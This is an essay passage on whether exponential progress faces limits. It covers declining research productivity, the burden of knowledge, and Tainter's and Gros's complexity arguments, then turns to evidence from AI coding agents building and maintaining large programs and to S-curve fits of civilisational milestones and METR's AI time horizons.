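Both calculations are right, but they answer different questions. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition for convenience and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. The percentage measure is the one to use when forecasting whether chips will keep doubling, because the forecast depends on how much research each doubling takes.

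Guzey and colleagues make a stronger case about medicine. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life saved rather than percentage gains, because life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line. But if economists choose the measure of an idea to fit the past pace of progress, output looks steady whatever that pace was, and research productivity appears to fall whenever the number of researchers rises. The medical results also do not show a steady decline. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial rose in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006.

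### Whether new fields reset the curve

Diminishing returns in one technology need not slow technology as a whole if a new one takes over, as in Kurzweil's account of successive S-curves. A study of vacuum tubes alone would have made the prospects for computing look worse than they were.

Bloom and colleagues reply with figures for the whole American economy, which include every new field. They measure output by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while productivity growth roughly halved. New industries such as electronics and biotechnology appeared in those decades but did not prevent the decline. According to the blog Nintil, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found a similar result outside the United States in 2020.

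Returns to research diminish much faster in some fields than in others. Bloom and colleagues assume that research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level a technology has reached, so a larger β means that productivity falls faster as the technology advances. Steady growth at a rate g then requires research effort to grow at a rate of βg to offset the fall in productivity. β is therefore the yearly rate at which research productivity falls, divided by the technology's growth rate. For chips, these rates are 7% and 35%, which gives a β of 0.2.

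| Output measured | Period | Growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Cotton yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |

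Among the cases with diminishing returns, the effect is mildest for chips. Doubling the number of transistors raises the research effort needed for the next percentage gain by about 15 per cent, while doubling the economy's productivity multiplies it by more than ten. Research productivity in chips fell quickly only because the industry went through so many doublings. Cotton is the one exception to the general decline, but only if research into pesticides and herbicides is counted. With seed research alone, its research productivity fell by 3.4 per cent a year.

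### Patents and the link to growth

The figures for the whole economy can make poor adoption look like failed research, a weakness the chip figures mostly avoid. If seed companies bred a better variety every year but farmers did not buy it, yields would stall, and by Bloom's method the researchers would appear to have failed. The example comes from the magazine Asterisk, which sides with a recent challenge to the whole finding.

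*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) makes that challenge. It treats turning research into ideas and turning ideas into growth as separate steps, and uses patents to count ideas. Its data cover US private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Over that period, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose overall but fell among firms listed on the stock market, the group earlier researchers had mostly studied.

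Fort and colleagues also estimate how a firm's patents respond when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, 10 per cent more spending went with about 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it went with about 4.8 per cent more. Even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its research spending would get only about 40 per cent more patents. Returns therefore diminish within a firm at any given time, but Fort and colleagues dispute that they have got worse over the decades.

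The extra patents do not seem trivial. The number of breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, also rose relative to spending, threefold according to Asterisk. Patents predict growth in a firm's sales per worker about as well as they used to. Growth after 2002 was weaker for reasons common to all firms, regardless of what they patented. Asterisk suggests that markets may have become worse at moving business from less productive firms to more productive ones. If so, the slowdown comes from a contingent limit that better policy might remove.

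*Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that patents are a poor measure of innovation because productivity growth has not risen along with them. This assumes that more ideas would bring faster growth, which is what Fort and colleagues are questioning. They raise a more serious caveat themselves, which is that patents cover only some ideas and the others may have become harder to find. American courts also made software much easier to patent in the 1990s, while manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent to 12. Some of the rise in patents may therefore have come from firms being able to patent more rather than discovering more.

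These objections barely weaken the result for chips, because a transistor count describes the chip itself and does not fall when customers are slow to adopt new chips or markets are badly run. The claim that each doubling of transistors takes more research than the last remains well supported, even though it now looks doubtful that research productivity has fallen across the whole economy.

### The burden of knowledge

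One explanation for rising effort is that later researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, as Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower subject, in which case they need colleagues who know the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip because neither of them knew how.

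Jones tested this on US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technical categories he examined. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. Jones also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a website of public records. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about eight months a decade. Those inventors were not a random sample, so the age figure is less reliable than the others.

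Teams might also have grown because email made collaboration easier, or because firms became more generous about naming people as inventors. Jones found some evidence against this by estimating how much earlier knowledge each patent rested on, tracing the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Fields with more knowledge behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors, which a general improvement in communication would not explain. But inventors in those fields did not start inventing any later. Jones argues that few people would enter a field that required years of extra study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge narrow their expertise instead.

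This mechanism is much like the one behind Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, but it has been measured, and the measurements suggest a fairly mild effect. If co-inventors share the credit equally, each one's share of a patent fell from 0.58 to 0.43, or about 1.2 per cent a year. By Bloom's figures, research productivity in the American economy fell by about 2.7 per cent a year between the 1980s and the 2000s, so larger teams would account for a little under half of the decline. The eight-month delay in starting adds very little, because it is less than 2 per cent of a forty-year career.

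### Tainter on complexity and collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter had by then made a much broader claim about diminishing returns. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) quotes his description of this complexity, which includes a society's size, its number of specialised roles, and the mechanisms that organise them into a working whole. Maintaining all of this takes energy and materials.

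In Tainter's account, a society adopts the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so each later one brings less benefit for its cost. The society keeps adding officials, soldiers or infrastructure to deal with new problems. Eventually it spends so much on maintaining these that it has no reserves for a bad harvest or an invasion, and many of its members would be better off with less organisation. It may then collapse, by which Tainter means a rapid loss of complexity. His best-known example is the later Roman Empire, which enlarged its army and administration and raised taxes mainly to keep what it already held.

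In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used US patent records to look for diminishing returns in modern invention. In a companion chapter, *Productivity of Invention*, Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky conclude that the usual optimism about future innovation "may be unwarranted". Jones's figures support this conclusion, since they show more inventors per patent than before. Fort and colleagues found more patents per dollar, which is consistent with Jones's figures because a patent can list more inventors without costing more.

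Patent records can show that each invention takes more inventors, but not that a society is near collapse. A society whose returns are falling can stop adding complexity once the next addition would use more resources than it brings in. Collapse would follow only if the society could neither stop nor simplify. Girard and colleagues argue that complexity creates "ratchet effects", in which people come to depend on a technology and cannot easily give it up. That is plausible for electricity grids, but people sometimes simplify on purpose, as the developers of OpenSSL did when they deleted a tenth of their code. A cheap new source of energy can also support more complexity, as fossil fuels did. Whether a particular society could simplify or find such a source depends on its politics and resources, which patent records don't measure.

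### Gros's complexity barrier

The physicist Claudius Gros used the term "complexity barrier" for something less dramatic. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, proposes that measurable progress in science grows as a power of the resources that go into it:

progress ∝ (resources)^α

The exponent α is below 1 and falls towards zero as the task becomes more complex. In the extreme case, progress grows only with the logarithm of resources, as in Vinge's relation between hardware and software, so linear progress requires exponential growth in resources.

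Gros's example of the extreme case is life expectancy. The highest national life expectancy for women has risen steadily since about 1840, by about 2.4 years per decade. Spending on health care has grown roughly exponentially for at least the last half-century of that period. The early gains came from simple hygiene, while the recent ones needed expensive drugs and equipment. This is weak evidence about research, though, because most health spending pays for care, much of which makes people more comfortable without making them live longer. Gros also acknowledges that the reasons for the growth in spending are disputed.

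Gros's figures for weather forecasting are better, because forecasters have scored themselves on the same task for decades. The error in Germany's forecasts halved about every ten years for one-day forecasts and about every forty for seven-day forecasts. Gros assumes that the computing power available to forecasters doubled every year and a half. Halving the error therefore took about 100 times as much computing for one-day forecasts, and would take about 100 million times as much for seven-day forecasts. Better satellites and models also contributed, so the return on computing alone was even lower.

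A new method can change how much research effort each further advance requires. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on about forty years of weather data, beat the leading conventional model on about 90 per cent of the measures DeepMind tested. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. However, conventional models had helped to produce the training data, so GraphCast depended on the research effort already put into them.

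Gros says that his barrier is not hard, since forecasters and doctors keep advancing as long as their resources keep growing. He makes a partial exception for forecasts two or three weeks ahead. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow so quickly that useful forecasts at that range may be impossible with any reasonable amount of resources.

### How long research effort can grow

What happens to exponential progress therefore depends on research effort. Suppose that effort stops growing altogether. With g as the growth rate at that moment, Bloom's formula gives

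A(t) = A₀ · (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

For chips, with β at 0.2 and g at 35 per cent, this is A₀(1 + 0.07t)⁵. The table compares it with two cases in which effort keeps growing. It does not include any physical constraints, such as the size of atoms.

| Growth in research effort | Density after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 33 times | 1,100 times | 1.2 million times |
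| 2% a year | 18 times | 150 times | 4,100 times |
| None | 14 times | 80 times | 790 times |

Even with constant research effort, density never reaches a ceiling, but its growth is no longer exponential. The yearly growth rate falls from 35 per cent to about 9 per cent after forty years.

A single industry can keep increasing its research effort for a long time by hiring people away from other industries, but a whole economy can't. American research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year from the 1930s, while the population grew by only about 1 per cent, so most of the increase came from devoting a larger share of the country's resources to research. If one worker in a hundred did research and that share grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach one in ten after 77 years and the entire workforce after about 154. Other countries can add researchers, as China has done on a very large scale,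 but the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s.

If research effort eventually grew by only 1 per cent a year, a β of 3.4 would imply productivity growth of about 0.3 per cent a year. At that rate, output per worker would double in roughly 240 years. AI systems that do research could speed up this growth, although the Economic Innovation Group, where one of Fort's co-authors works, questions whether a shortage of research is holding growth back.

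## Whether the limit lies in human understanding: software written by AI

The burden of knowledge falls on people, who all start out knowing nothing and have perhaps forty working years to learn. Many arguments that software must stop growing similarly assume that a program becomes unmanageable once it grows beyond its programmers' understanding. If human understanding sets the limit, that limit may not apply to programs that AI systems write.

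### Dijkstra on the programmer's skull

Dijkstra gave this idea its best-known form in his Turing Award lecture of 1972, when he said that a competent programmer is aware of "the strictly limited size of his own skull" and so avoids clever tricks. He did not think that programs had therefore reached their maximum size. Some people believed that the effort of designing a program had to grow with the square of its length, but Dijkstra argued that with suitable abstraction it need only grow in proportion. (Nested modules have the same effect on the number of interactions.)

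Dijkstra treated the limits of human understanding as fixed and wanted programmers to write programs that stayed within them. Another approach is to give the work to AI. This helps only if human understanding is what limits the growth of programs, and if AI systems can handle more of a program than people can.

Human understanding does not set a maximum size for programs. Nobody understands all of Linux or all of Google's repository, and both keep growing. But human understanding affects how quickly and safely people can change a program, because a developer has to learn how a module works before changing it.

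Many current language models can take in about a million tokens at once. If a line of code averages ten tokens, that is about 100,000 lines, far more than anyone could keep in mind word for word. Linux is more than 400 times that size, so an AI system working on it has to choose what to read and rely on the interfaces for the rest, much as a person does. A company can also start a thousand copies of an AI programmer without hiring or training anybody, although each copy normally begins with no memory of earlier work except what previous copies wrote down.

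Lanier gave a reason to expect less from AI systems. In his essay on Edge, he wrote that some of the failings behind bad software "might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code". He meant the shortcuts that programmers take because planning for future programmers takes extra work, not because the human brain is limited. An AI system that has to pass tests for its current task faces the same trade-off, although the future programmer is often another copy of the same system. Engineers call the extra work that such shortcuts cause later technical debt.

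### Large programs that agents have written

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human help. One of the best-documented large programs written by such agents is a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks in early 2026.

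Each agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the others', and began again in a fresh session. No agent was in charge. After nearly 2,000 sessions the compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor. It also passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. The total cost was just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line.

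With middle ratings, the COCOMO formula would give about 465 person-months for a program of that length, or $9.3 million at $20,000 a month. The comparison overstates what the agents achieved, because COCOMO estimates the effort for finished products and this compiler was unfinished. It relied on GCC, the standard free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The code it produced was also less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

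Brooks would have recognised one of the difficulties, which was dividing the work. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, and were no better than one agent. Carlini divided the task by compiling a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

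Regressions were harder to deal with. Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke something that had worked before. Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from merging such changes, but several of the compiler's weaknesses remained even though he tried hard to fix them. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities.

However, those limits had moved from one model to the next. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and its successor produced one that compiled Linux.

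In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported a bigger job, the translation of 535,496 lines of Bun into another programming language in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser.

Translating a program is an easier test of agents than designing a new one of the same length. The old program already defines what the new one should do in every case and how to divide it into modules. If the old program has a good test suite, agents can immediately check whether a translated piece works. They can also run both versions on the same input and compare the results. Much of the work can be divided file by file. In Brooks's terms, people have already dealt with most of the essential complexity.

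The C compiler had some of the same advantages, since C has a published standard and GCC could serve as a reference. Both projects show that agents can write very large programs when correct behavior is defined outside the program. They are weaker evidence about whether agents can keep extending a program they designed themselves.

### Programs that agents design and extend

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests that ability with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. At later checkpoints, it must extend the tool to handle JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, make corrections automatically, and support three more languages. At each checkpoint, the agent sees only the new requirements and its own earlier code, never the tests. If it wrote Python's rules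 into every function of its first version, it has to rewrite much of that code later.

None of the 15 models in the study completed a whole problem with every test passing. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8 per cent. This measure is severe because tests from earlier checkpoints still count. An agent that got each new checkpoint right 80 per cent of the time, and never repaired an old fault, would on average score only about 54 per cent on a problem with five checkpoints. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 per cent of checkpoints when only the new checkpoint's tests counted, and 66.8 per cent when only the tests of that checkpoint's main functions counted.

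Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far complexity collected in a few large functions. They gave each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

"Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions whose cyclomatic complexity is above 10. It rose in 77 per cent of runs. In one of these runs, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92, so its weight increased about 18-fold. The agent had repeated nearly the same code for seven options instead of writing it once.

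Erosion averaged 0.34 in 473 human Python projects on GitHub, half the agents' average of 0.68. It rose over time in 53 per cent of the human projects. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the human projects were ones that people had thought worth maintaining, while the agents were told only to satisfy the specification. When GPT-5.5 was told to avoid bloated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. In most of these trials, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

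Erosion had almost no correlation with passing the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Longer programs were more expensive to extend, but concentrated complexity by itself mattered little, at least in programs this small.

Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes models released in September 2026. The table compares some of them with earlier models from the same companies. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of checkpoints passed.

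| Model and effort setting | All tests, old and new | New tests only | Main functions only | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, high | 9.7 | 21.9 | 56.1 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2 | 17.3 | 57.7 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 |

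Newer models generally do better, but not by much on the strictest measure, which requires passing the full set of tests. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is three checkpoints out of 196, which could easily be due to luck or a higher effort setting. From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra, failures on the main functions fell by about 30 per cent, but failures on the full set of tests fell by only 7 per cent.

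Erosion shows no steady trend. Opus 5.5 scored 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra high effort, where it passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

Designing code for others to use also remains difficult for AI agents. LibraryDesignBench measures how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. Snorkel AI reports that the leading model, Opus 5.5, has a pass rate of 48.9 per cent.

*SlopCodeBench* uses small programs invented for the benchmark. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 98 development goals, averaging 570 lines of code each, from the histories of seven well-known open-source projects. An agent had to complete a stream of these goals in one repository, building on its own work. Models that score over 80 per cent on isolated tasks scored at most 38 per cent here, on a measure that rewards working features and penalises regressions. Claude Opus 4.6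 scored highest on that measure. No model fully completed more than 13.4 per cent of the goals.

Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they did not keep the old ones working. Faults accumulated faster than agents repaired them, spread to later tasks that relied on the broken code, and eventually stopped progress. Agents that were disciplined about exploring the code and running tests lasted longer. Unrepaired faults stalled these projects, though someone who saw only the end of one could easily think it had reached a maximum size.

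### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

A fall in an agent's scores during a long project has at least two possible causes. The later tasks may be harder in themselves, or the agent's earlier work may be making them harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these causes by running every later task twice, with the same agent and tests. They used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agent started one run from the code that human developers had written for the earlier changes, and the other from the code it had written for those changes itself.

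Five agent systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. All ten combinations of system and model did worse in that condition, and the average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task of a sequence to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs began with identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

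The gap was wider when success also required all the tests from earlier tasks to pass:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole disadvantage came from cases where the agent had left something broken. When its earlier code passed every earlier test, the agent did about as well with that code as with the developers' code. Pan and colleagues left out tasks that the earlier code had solved and a few that they could not check. They could then rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point with 95 per cent confidence.

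The 1.9 per cent figure makes the agents look worse than they are, because to succeed in those cases an agent had to repair a fault that nobody had mentioned and pass tests it could not see. But the agents also did 7.6 points worse on the new task itself. In one project, an agent had to enable a program to read changes to a file from a piece of text. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the tests. On the next task, the agent found its own faulty method in the code, copied it, and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' version, it copied the correct method and passed.

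These results make Lanier's worry look more manageable. Much of the debt consisted of faults that tests could detect, and developers can run the old tests after every change. The agents in the experiment did not have access to the tests, which made their work harder than it would be in a well-run project.

The projects were small, however. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, and the median change by the original developers altered 17 lines outside the tests. Three tasks are also too few to show what happens over years.

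Even in this study, tests did not catch everything. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The human developer defined two missing names once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the lines that needed them at the time. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. When the project's developers later used the two names elsewhere, 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version because the names were undefined.

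Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that such hidden problems can be considerable. They removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them, keeping only replacements that passed the same existing tests as the human originals. They then gave agents a further task on both the human and agent versions. The experiment drew on 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks.

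Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7, whose success rate fell 13.1 points, from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent. In 454 cases, agents succeeded with only one of the two versions of the code, and in 64 per cent of these it was the human-written version.

One cause was how programs handled bad input. Where a human programmer's function stopped with an error if a value was missing, an agent's might silently substitute a default, and no existing test covered the difference. When the agent's code had this kind of difference, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high.

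The two studies reached different results for code that passes its tests, and the reason is not clear. Patel and colleagues used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and many of their tasks affected more files. The people who wrote the follow-up tasks could also see the human version, which may have given it an advantage. A disadvantage of AI-written code that appears mainly in larger programs would fit both sets of results, but neither study tested that directly.

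In three studies, standard measures of complexity hardly predicted which code would cause trouble for agents. Cyclomatic complexity did not explain the difference in Patel's study, none of the six properties that Pan's group examined predicted when an agent's own code would lead to failure, and the correlation for erosion in *SlopCodeBench* was weak. Agents in these studies coped about as well with convoluted code as with tidy code. Perhaps they are better than people at reading long, repetitive functions, or perhaps none of these programs was large enough for convoluted code to matter.

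*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a much larger comparison, in which agents will redo fixes from the histories of large open-source projects and the researchers will measure the technical debt in both versions. Despite the title, only the study's design has been published so far.

### Code written and software released

Benchmarks leave out the people who normally work alongside agents. In 2025 Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, with similar projects that had not. Developers added several times as much code in the first month after adoption, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both stayed high. Hao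 He's team estimated that the added complexity was one reason development slowed again.

This seems to conflict with the finding that complexity hardly affects agents. The most likely explanation is that people were still reading and correcting most of the code in these projects, so the limits of human understanding still applied. Cursor's models were also much weaker in 2024 and early 2025, when the projects adopted it, than they are today.

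According to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, applied to programming instead of processors, gives a rough idea of why. Suppose that writing code was 36 per cent of the work behind each release, and that AI made this part 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then becomes

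1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3

times as fast, which matches the 30 per cent increase in releases. If writing code took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56 per cent, because the remaining work of deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and releasing it would take as long as before.

The 36 per cent figure was chosen to fit the two results, so the calculation does not prove that testing and review kept releases down. Some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody intended to release, and a shortage of customers would also limit releases. But the calculation shows that a huge increase in code can produce a modest increase in released software even if there is no limit on how complex a program can be.

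Reading the code is a large part of that remaining work. At 300 lines an hour, a reasonable speed for careful review, one person would need about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year, to read the 535,496 lines of the Bun port, which agents produced in 11 days. A firm using agents this fast has to hire many more reviewers, let AI systems review the code, or release code that no person has read. Carlini, who used to test companies' software for security flaws, calls the thought of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified "a real concern".

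### Where the limit now lies

None of this evidence suggests a fixed ceiling. The C compiler project must have seemed to reach one in its last few days, when changes were breaking old features about as often as they added new ones. But Opus 4.5 had got stuck much earlier on the same project, so the limit came from the model and the tests and had little to do with how complex a compiler can be.

The evidence better fits a limit that moves with each new model. It has moved quickly for large tasks with a clear right answer, such as the compiler, and slowly for tasks in which agents must design a program and keep every part working. The results are still compatible with strongly diminishing returns, since a new generation of models gained only three more checkpoints out of 196.

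Testing and review are the most likely limits on agents at present. Pan's group found no measurable disadvantage once the earlier tests passed, and Carlini's agents made better progress whenever he improved their tests. Money and computing power can ease this practical limit. Machine-checked proofs could also help where someone can state exactly what a program must do.

Better testing does not remove the need for understanding. The missing names in the scheduling program and the silent defaults in Patel's study went unnoticed because nobody had thought to test for them. Somebody has to know what a program is for to notice that a test is missing. Dijkstra's limit may therefore have shifted from the code, which people no longer need to hold in mind line by line, to the requirements, which can also become too complicated for one person to grasp. Agents can suggest requirements and write tests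 for them, but if they misunderstand what users want, the program and its tests can contain the same mistake.

The greatest uncertainty is about size. Linux is more than 20,000 times as long as the median project in Pan's study. Because the work of rechecking a whole program after every change grows roughly with the square of its size, methods that take little work at 2,000 lines may take a great deal at 40 million. Google maintains far more code than that, but it has many people who know their own part of it well. Only a much longer experiment than these could show whether agents could maintain a system of that size for years without such people.

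## What limits imply for forecasts of exponential progress

Forecasters cannot wait for an experiment of that length, so they extrapolate from past data. A limit matters to them only if it changes the projected trend. A ceiling, rising difficulty and a shortage of computing power each change the trend differently, sometimes so late that past data show little sign of it.

### How much warning an S-curve gives

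The logistic formula can be written N = K/(1 + ce^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling and c is a constant. The exponential that it follows at first is E = (K/c)e^(rt), and combining the two gives

1/N = 1/E + 1/K

Multiplying by N and rearranging gives N/E = 1 − N/K. A logistic quantity that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is therefore the same percentage below its matching exponential. The gap is 1 per cent at 1 per cent of the ceiling, 10 per cent at 10 per cent, and 50 per cent at the halfway point.

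When logistic growth has fallen 10 per cent below its early exponential trend, the gap is still hard to see in noisy data, yet growth is only 3.2 doubling times from half its ceiling. For something that doubles every four months, that is about 13 months. However, a forecaster who is sure that a ceiling exists does not need to know its height precisely, because raising it tenfold delays the halfway point by only 3.3 doubling times.

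### Modis's milestones

Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to history for more than twenty years, thinks the halfway point has arrived for civilisation as a whole. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, lists 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI. He assumes that all are equally important, and that importance is the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then simply the inverse of the gap. These are the latest six:

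| Milestone | Year | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aircraft | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | About 27 (forecast) |

Modis fits a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of a logistic quantity, and finds that it peaks just before AI. He concludes that complexity is at or near its maximum and that later milestones will add less.

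His claim is easier to test than most claims about ceilings, because the S-curve and the exponential are far apart at the halfway point. The total should be half what the matching exponential gives, and the rate of increase should be a quarter of the exponential's, so the gap between milestones should be four times as long.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to 28 milestones beginning with the Big Bang, and found that they described the data about equally well except at the last point. The exponential put the next milestone in 2009 and four more by 2021, while the logistic put the next in 2033. Modis counted none of the exponential's five milestones as having occurred. If AI in 2023 is the next milestone, neither curve predicted its date well, since it came 14 years later than the exponential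 predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic did.

The result also depends heavily on dates chosen by hand. The last milestone includes social media, which hundreds of millions of people were using by 2010, and neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012. Dating the milestone to 2012 would shorten the last gap from 28 years to 17, and the acceleration would show no sign of a peak. People also take time to recognise which recent events were important. If a list omits an important event from its final decades, its last gap will be too long and will look like a slowdown.

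Modis calls the method a rough guide and says the choice of milestones is subjective, although he checked it against lists from eminent scientists. He supports the method with an analogy to cream stirred into coffee, which looks most intricate halfway through the mixing. But the coffee cup is a closed system, and human society takes in energy from outside. The analogy gives no reason to expect the peak in this century rather than another.

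### An S-curve fitted to AI systems

AI has a shorter but better-measured record. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives software tasks to both people and AI systems. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

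*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the 15 leading systems in METR's data through November 2025. The curve's halfway point is 6 June 2025, so growth on this curve had already begun to slow. The S-curve's average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But squared errors in raw time give most of the weight to the few systems with the longest horizons, and the S-curve has one more adjustable parameter.

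An S-curve levels off at twice its value at the halfway point. In its revised figures of January 2026, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a time horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, 214 minutes. A curve with its halfway point between those two values would level off between about two and seven hours. METR then put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, which is above that range.

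Ge and colleagues said they were testing how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own. Their second model treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. In this model, the first curve passed its halfway point in November 2024 and the second would do so in June 2026, after which only a new breakthrough could keep growth exponential. Kurzweil also describes progress as a succession of S-curves, but he is more confident that the next one will arrive.

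METR's tasks are too short to test the second model. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March had already lowered some recent figures by up to 20 per cent, twice the gap between an S-curve and an exponential when the S-curve is at a tenth of its ceiling.

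Equal steps in the horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading systems passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth then may overstate their progress. For 29 per cent of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

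### Feedback against rising difficulty

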